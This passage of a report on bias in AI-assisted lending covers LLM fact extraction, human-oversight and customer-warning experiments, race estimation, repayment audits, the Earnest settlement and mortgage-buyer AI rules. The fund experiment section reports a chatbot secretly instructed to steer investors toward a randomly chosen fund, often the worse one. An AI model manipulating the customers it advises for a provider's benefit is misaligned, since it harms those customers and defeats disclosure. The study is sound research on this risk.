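The median reduction across all nine models was 49%. GPT-5.2 got worse, probably because it extracted facts inconsistently. Rewriting the extraction prompts after a failure only reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's changed outcomes from five in 300 to four.

These figures provide little evidence about racial bias in lending. They combine results from changes in identity, wording and source prestige across all ten fields. The models also showed no identity effect in loan decisions before extraction, so extraction had none to reduce. The fixed rule was a short scoring formula, not a validated credit model, so the full arrangement remains untested in lending.

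The lending rule also shows how bias could return, because it scores everyone the same way but can't correct a biased label. The language model had to label the applicant's credit as good, fair or poor, employment as stable or unstable, and debts as low, medium or high. Good credit earned two points, stable employment one and low debts one, and two points were enough for approval. A freelancer with fair credit and low debts would score two and get the loan if the model labeled the work stable, but would score one and be rejected if it labeled the same work unstable because of the name on the file.

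A lender should ask the language model for facts, such as "14 months in current job", instead of judgments, and for the page that states each fact. The credit model can then score those facts. Facts also make the swapped-identity check much easier, because the extracted fields should be identical whatever name is on the file. The lender should count missing fields for each group. If the language model often fails to read foreign payslips or records of informal income, the credit model may reject people whose documents show that they can afford the loan.

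## Human review, customer warnings and monitoring

Automated checks can flag a recommendation, but an underwriter or customer usually decides what to do with it. In experiments, neither underwriters nor customers reliably corrected biased advice, even when warned about the bias. A lender therefore also has to monitor its staff's decisions and the resulting loans.

### Professionals with fair and biased advice

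Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, tested human review on 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Most of the researchers work for the European Commission.

The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. As the job, each applicant added up numbers for five minutes. Each also received a loan of 100 points, which grew to 300, and could return any amount from zero to 300. The researchers then trained two kinds of model to predict who would do well. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and they strongly favored men and slightly favored Germans. Both kinds were conventional decision-tree models, not generative ones.

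Each professional then chose between two applicants 12 times, and earned more if the chosen applicants worked well or repaid more. About a third had no AI, a third saw grades from a fair model and a third saw grades from a generic one. The researchers told those who saw grades which kind of model had produced them, and warned users of the generic models that relying on the grades could lead them to discriminate.

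The warning made no detectable difference. The professionals followed the fair and generic models equally often and rated them as equally fair. Even when a model strongly favored one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. An underwriter who accepts nearly every recommendation would pass on much more of a model's bias.

The models still affected who got chosen. Without AI, the professionals slightly favored women, who had roughly a 54% chance of being chosen over otherwise similar men. With the fair models, this preference disappeared. The generic models shifted choices toward men, which the conference paper describes as discrimination against women. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a longer account of the experiment, suggests that this reversal occurred mainly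 among male professionals.

Nationality bias was harder to remove. The generic models made professionals less likely to choose Italians, but the fair models did not stop German professionals from favoring Germans. A model that ignores nationality can't correct a reviewer's bias, because the reviewer still sees the applicant's nationality in the file.

#### The bankers' results

The longer report gives some separate results for the 705 bankers. Those who worked without AI showed no significant bias by gender, nationality or age, and gave more weight to income than the hiring professionals did. The table shows how many points their chosen borrowers repaid on a loan of 100.

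| Advice | Repaid by the borrowers they chose | Repaid if they had followed the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 109.1 | |
| Fair model | 107.2 | 114.9 |
| Generic model | 109.8 | 119.8 |

The average applicant repaid 108 points, so the bankers did about as well as if they had chosen at random. The models' advantage may be overstated because the researchers did not test them on separate applicants. A lending game also leaves out most of the information a real underwriter has, such as a credit history.

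The report does not give the models' effect on discrimination among bankers alone. Since bankers without AI showed no gender bias, the reduction in gender bias may have come mostly from the hiring professionals. The experiment therefore gives better evidence that human review can fail than it does of how much a fair model would help a lender.

### What reviewers need

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) considers human oversight effective only if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. By that standard, the bankers' review was not effective, even though every banker was free to reject the model's advice.

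An underwriter who reviews one denied application at a time can't tell whether the model would have approved it with a different name or neighborhood, unless the lender provides the result of a test that swaps those details.

Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of the professionals, who asked for clearer guidance on when to override a model and for feedback on how their decisions turned out. They also said they would put their employer's guidelines ahead of their own view of fairness. Telling staff to "use judgment" is therefore unlikely to help if the lender mainly rewards speed or agreement with the model.

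A useful rule would state what justifies an override. An underwriter might reject a recommendation because the file contains income that the model missed, or because the file does not support a reason given for denial. A feeling that the applicant seems reliable would not be enough, since it can reflect the reviewer's own preferences. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend that reviewers explain their overrides and that someone else check them for bias. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) adds that reviewers should see data on their own performance and possible biases.

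Reviewers also need access to everything required to evaluate a decision and the power to override it without fear of repercussions, according to *Effective Human Oversight of Automated Decision Making Systems* (2025), a summary of the EDPS paper by the law firm Fox Rothschild.

These proposals are sensible, but the experiment did not test them. A lender can test its own reviewers by mixing files with recommendations it knows to be wrong into their regular work, such as a refusal citing a missed payment that isn't on the credit report. If reviewers accept most of these recommendations, adding more reviewers probably won't help.

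### Warning the customer

A common proposal is to warn customers that a chatbot's advice may be biased or that its provider has a financial interest. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, tested the second kind of warning in an online experiment with 3,700 people, 2,300 of whom acted as investors.

Each investor first decided how much of a regular income of 100 units to put into an index fund, then chose between two funds that tracked the same invented index. Fund A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value. Fund B charged 6 units per purchase and 3% of the final value. For a regular investment of x, the investor keeps an amount proportional to

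(x − purchase fee) × (1 − final fee).

Someone investing 45 units at a time would keep 43 × 0.91 = 39.1 with Fund A and 39 × 0.97 = 37.8 with Fund B. At 100 units, they would keep 89.2 with Fund A and 91.2 with Fund B. Fund A is better up to 66 units and Fund B above that, whatever the market does, so every investor had a right answer that didn't depend on their attitude to risk.

Some investors chose alone. Others talked to a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini, which the researchers had secretly instructed to promote a randomly chosen fund. In one version, the chatbot appeared as a neutral AI adviser. In another, it came from the investor's bank, and the researchers told investors that the bank would receive a bonus depending on their choice. Another group talked to a fellow participant, who earned a commission if the investor chose a particular fund.

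Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. The table shows the percentage who did so with advice.

| Adviser | Promoted the better fund | Promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot, with the interest disclosed | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Human without financial training | 80.1% | 48.8% |

When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, disclosing the bank's interest raised the share of good choices by only 0.8 percentage points. The uncertainty range extends to about 9 points, which would still leave most of the harm. The chatbot also misled more people than the human advisers did. A smaller group of professional financial advisers came closer to matching its influence.

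The disclosure was rather vague, because investors did not know which fund would earn the bank its bonus. A warning that named the fund might work better. But Greubel and colleagues cite an experiment by Salvi and colleagues in which explicitly disclosing sponsorship did not significantly reduce a chatbot's influence on what people chose.

#### Biased advice and bias between groups

The fund experiment tested advice that favors a seller, not whether the chatbot treated women differently from men or whether a warning about such treatment would help. The closest evidence on such warnings comes from the study by Gaudeul and colleagues, in which professionals followed the generic models just as often after reading that the models could lead to discrimination.

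A warning about group bias is also unlikely to help much, because customers can't tell how to correct for the bias. A woman who reads that "this advice may reflect gender bias" doesn't know what the chatbot would have told a man, or whether to invest more or less as a result. By contrast, an investor who distrusts the bank's chatbot can calculate what each fund would pay.

A second opinion from another chatbot may help more against a seller's influence than against a gender gap. When the researchers asked GPT-5 mini to identify the better fund without telling it to promote one, it was right 99% of the time. Foltyn and Olsson found the gender gap in different companies' chatbots, so another chatbot might well share it.

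Herweg, one of the researchers, argues in a University of Bayreuth press release (2026) that transparency is not enough. He argues that providers should also have to align their advice with customers' interests and submit to monitoring and auditing. The experiment supports the claim that transparency is not enough, but it did not test monitoring.

### Monitoring real decisions

Unlike a scenario test, monitoring follows real applicants through the whole process, including what staff do. At a minimum, a lender should record each recommendation, the final decision, the interest rate and the reasons given, then compare these records between groups of applicants.

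A sudden change in these figures is more informative than a steady gap, which may reflect financial differences. If one group's approval ratio has stayed near 0.90 for a year and falls to 0.80 in the month after a model update, with no change in who applies, the update is the likely cause. Testing pairs of applications that differ only in an identity cue can then show whether the model is responding to that cue.

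#### Estimating race

Outside mortgage lending, US lenders generally may not record applicants' race. They have to estimate it, usually with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines surname and neighborhood:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race).

Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are White, and 3 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 White Americans live in a certain area. The method multiplies the two figures for each group, which gives 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for Black people and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for White people. It therefore estimates a 67% chance (1.2 ÷ 1.8) that someone with that surname in that area is Black.

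Errors in these estimates of race usually make gaps between groups look smaller than they are. Suppose a lender approves 80% of White applicants and 60% of Black applicants. If 30% of the people it labels Black are really White, and 5% of those it labels White are really Black, it will measure approval rates of 66% for Black applicants and 79% for White applicants, a gap of 13 percentage points instead of 20. Coots and colleagues cite research suggesting that using estimated race can make disparities look significantly smaller than they are.

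But BISG can also make the measured gap larger than the real one. It tends to label people Black if they live in Black neighborhoods, so if a model penalizes those neighborhoods, the people it penalizes are also the ones BISG is most likely to label Black. A lender should therefore also compare outcomes by neighborhood, which doesn't require guessing anyone's race.

#### Overrides

Human reviewers can introduce a gap in refusal rates between groups, which tests of the model alone would miss. Suppose a model refuses 300 of 1,000 applicants in each of two groups. If reviewers overturn 60 of the refusals in Group A and 30 in Group B, the final refusal rates are 24% and 27%.

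The lender should count overrides in both directions for each group and each reviewer, and record the reasons. A very low override rate may mean that the model is good or that nobody is really checking it. Planting errors and seeing whether reviewers catch them can help show which is true.

#### Complaints and appeals

Complaints can reveal problems nobody thought to test for, such as a model that misreads a foreign payslip. But applicants seldom know how the lender treated anyone else, so complaints are a poor measure of how common bias is, and a lack of complaints about discrimination is very weak evidence that there is none.

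Appeals data is more useful if the lender records who appeals as well as who wins. Suppose 10% of refused applicants in Group A appeal, compared with 4% in Group B, and half the appeals in each group succeed. The appeals process is even-handed, but it corrects 5% of Group A's refusals and only 2% of Group B's. The lender could then review a random sample of refusals from both groups without waiting for appeals. The reviewer should not simply run the same model again.

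Successful appeals also lead to loans that the lender had first refused, and the borrowers' payments show whether those refusals were right. This evidence is limited because people who appeal successfully are probably stronger applicants than others who were refused.

### What repayment reveals

A matched-pair test can show that a model treats two people alike, but not whether the price it sets fits the risk. To check the price against the risk, a lender needs to know who repaid. The audit by Coots and colleagues, published in December 2025, examined 79,251 three-year personal loans that a US online lending platform made in 2019. Software made every approval and pricing decision without human involvement.

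The researchers compared the lender's profit on loans to each group. If interest rates match risk, loans to different groups should earn about the same return. Suppose 100 women and 100 men each borrow $1,000 for a year at 15%, and five of the women and seven of the men repay nothing. The lender gets back $109,250 from the women and $106,950 from the men, returns of 9.25% and 6.95%. It has charged the women too much, because they paid the same rate as the men but were less likely to default.

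For loans with monthly payments, the researchers used the internal rate of return, the rate r that solves

P = Σ Cₜ / (1 + r)ᵗ,

where P is the amount the group borrowed and Cₜ is what it paid back in month t, with the monthly rate then converted to a yearly one. Loans to women returned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7%, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Relative to their risk, women paid too much, while Black borrowers got somewhat favorable rates.

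Coots and colleagues checked two other explanations. The first was the lender's return targets, which were higher for riskier loans. But the targets for men and Black borrowers were among the highest, which should have made their loans more profitable. The second was that men and Black borrowers might have been better at shopping around and accepting only good offers. The pattern remained when the researchers estimated what would have happened if everyone had accepted the first offer.

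Errors in the risk estimates, described earlier, were therefore the most likely cause. The platform withheld its risk score, so the researchers rebuilt one from the same information. They also found that among borrowers charged the same rate, women defaulted less often than men, and Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers. An outside regulator could make this comparison with only interest rates, defaults and estimates of each borrower's group.

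A matched-pair test would not have found the problem, because the platform's model did not use race or gender and would have given both versions of every pair the same price.

Repayment data covers only people who got loans, so a lender could refuse qualified minority applicants at random and still show equal returns across groups on the loans it made. Full results for a three-year loan also take three years to arrive, and the lender may have replaced its model several times by then. Missed payments in the first few months would give an earlier but rougher signal.

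The platform used conventional machine learning, so the audit is not evidence about generative models. But the method requires only payments and group estimates, so a lender could use it whatever kind of model set the rates.

### What Massachusetts required of Earnest

Earnest, a student lender, agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations about its use of AI in lending (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Earnest denies the allegations and any violation of the law in the settlement agreement, the office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*. The agreement describes the company's original refinancing model as a scorecard for which people chose the variables and weights. Neither document indicates that Earnest used generative AI.

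The allegations covered several of the problems in this section:

- **An unfair variable.** Until September 2017, the refinancing model used the average loan default rate at the applicant's school. The state alleged that this penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones.
- **Unrecorded overrides.** Until 2018, underwriters could change the model's decisions and prices without a written policy or a consistent record. Internal messages discussed individual underwriters' biases.
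- **Copied decisions.** Earnest allegedly designed a later model partly to reproduce the earlier, arbitrary decisions.
- **Wrong denial reasons.** Staff picked reasons from a menu that left out some factors the models used, such as the school's default rate. If the real reason was missing, they picked another.
- **No testing.** Earnest allegedly never tested its models for disparate impact.

Giving a language model a fixed list of denial reasons, as in the mortgage experiment, is risky because the model has to choose a false reason or "other" if the true one isn't on the list.

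Under the settlement, Earnest must test its underwriting models for fair lending every year, and again after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee. It must let employees report concerns about bias without repercussions, and have a team to respond to them. It must document underwriters' decisions, keep the records for at least four years and put controls on overrides. It must also be able to check that each reason in a refusal notice is accurate.

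For every application, Earnest must keep the information the model received, its prediction, how staff used that prediction, the decision and any price offered. If the applicant took the loan, Earnest must also keep the repayment history. A lender with these records could run most of Coots and colleagues' analysis if it also estimated borrowers' race and gender. After an initial review and any corrections, Earnest must report to the attorney general every year for three years.

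Part of the case relied on federal disparate-impact rules that have since changed, but the state brought it under its own consumer protection law. The settlement shows what a regulator asked for after examining a lender's internal messages and models, though it doesn't define what the law requires of other lenders. Most of what the regulator asked for would apply equally well to a language model.

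### What Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac require

Most US mortgage lenders face more general rules from the mortgage buyers Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Lenders must follow these rules to keep selling loans to the two companies, according to Best Law Firms' *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Set New AI Standards for Mortgage Lenders*.

Fannie Mae's *Governance framework on use of artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), a letter of April 8, took effect on August 6. It applies to any AI, including generative AI, that a lender uses to make or service loans for Fannie Mae. The lender must have written policies for developing, using and maintaining its AI and for managing the risks. It must communicate these policies to the relevant staff and name someone to review them at least once a year. Vendors and subcontractors need controls that are at least as protective. If Fannie Mae asks, the lender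 must promptly disclose what AI it uses, why and how, and what safeguards it has. Fannie Mae updated the letter on October 21, so lenders should check these April requirements against the current version.

Freddie Mac's rules on AI took effect in March 2026. According to Lenders Compliance Group (2026), a consultancy that sells AI policies to mortgage lenders, they require formal policies for any AI used to make or service loans eligible for sale to Freddie Mac. They also cover executive oversight, documentation of AI uses, bias mitigation and risks from vendors.

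Fannie Mae's April letter requires AI to be "trustworthy and ethical" and lawful, but it doesn't mention bias testing, comparisons between groups or a pass mark. The Federal Housing Finance Agency, which regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, gave the two companies more specific guidance in a 2022 bulletin. National Mortgage Professional's *AI Governance in Mortgage Banking* reports that the bulletin covers bias mitigation, monitoring and model drift (a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change), and that this approach is now being extended to lenders.

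A lender could therefore probably satisfy the April letter with a well-written policy, without ever running a matched-pair test. Agarwal and colleagues note that practical methods for auditing bias in these systems remain limited, which may be one reason the rules focus on policies. But Fannie Mae can ask about safeguards at any time, and a lender that has kept its test results, override records and repayment data by group will be able to answer much better than one with only a policy.
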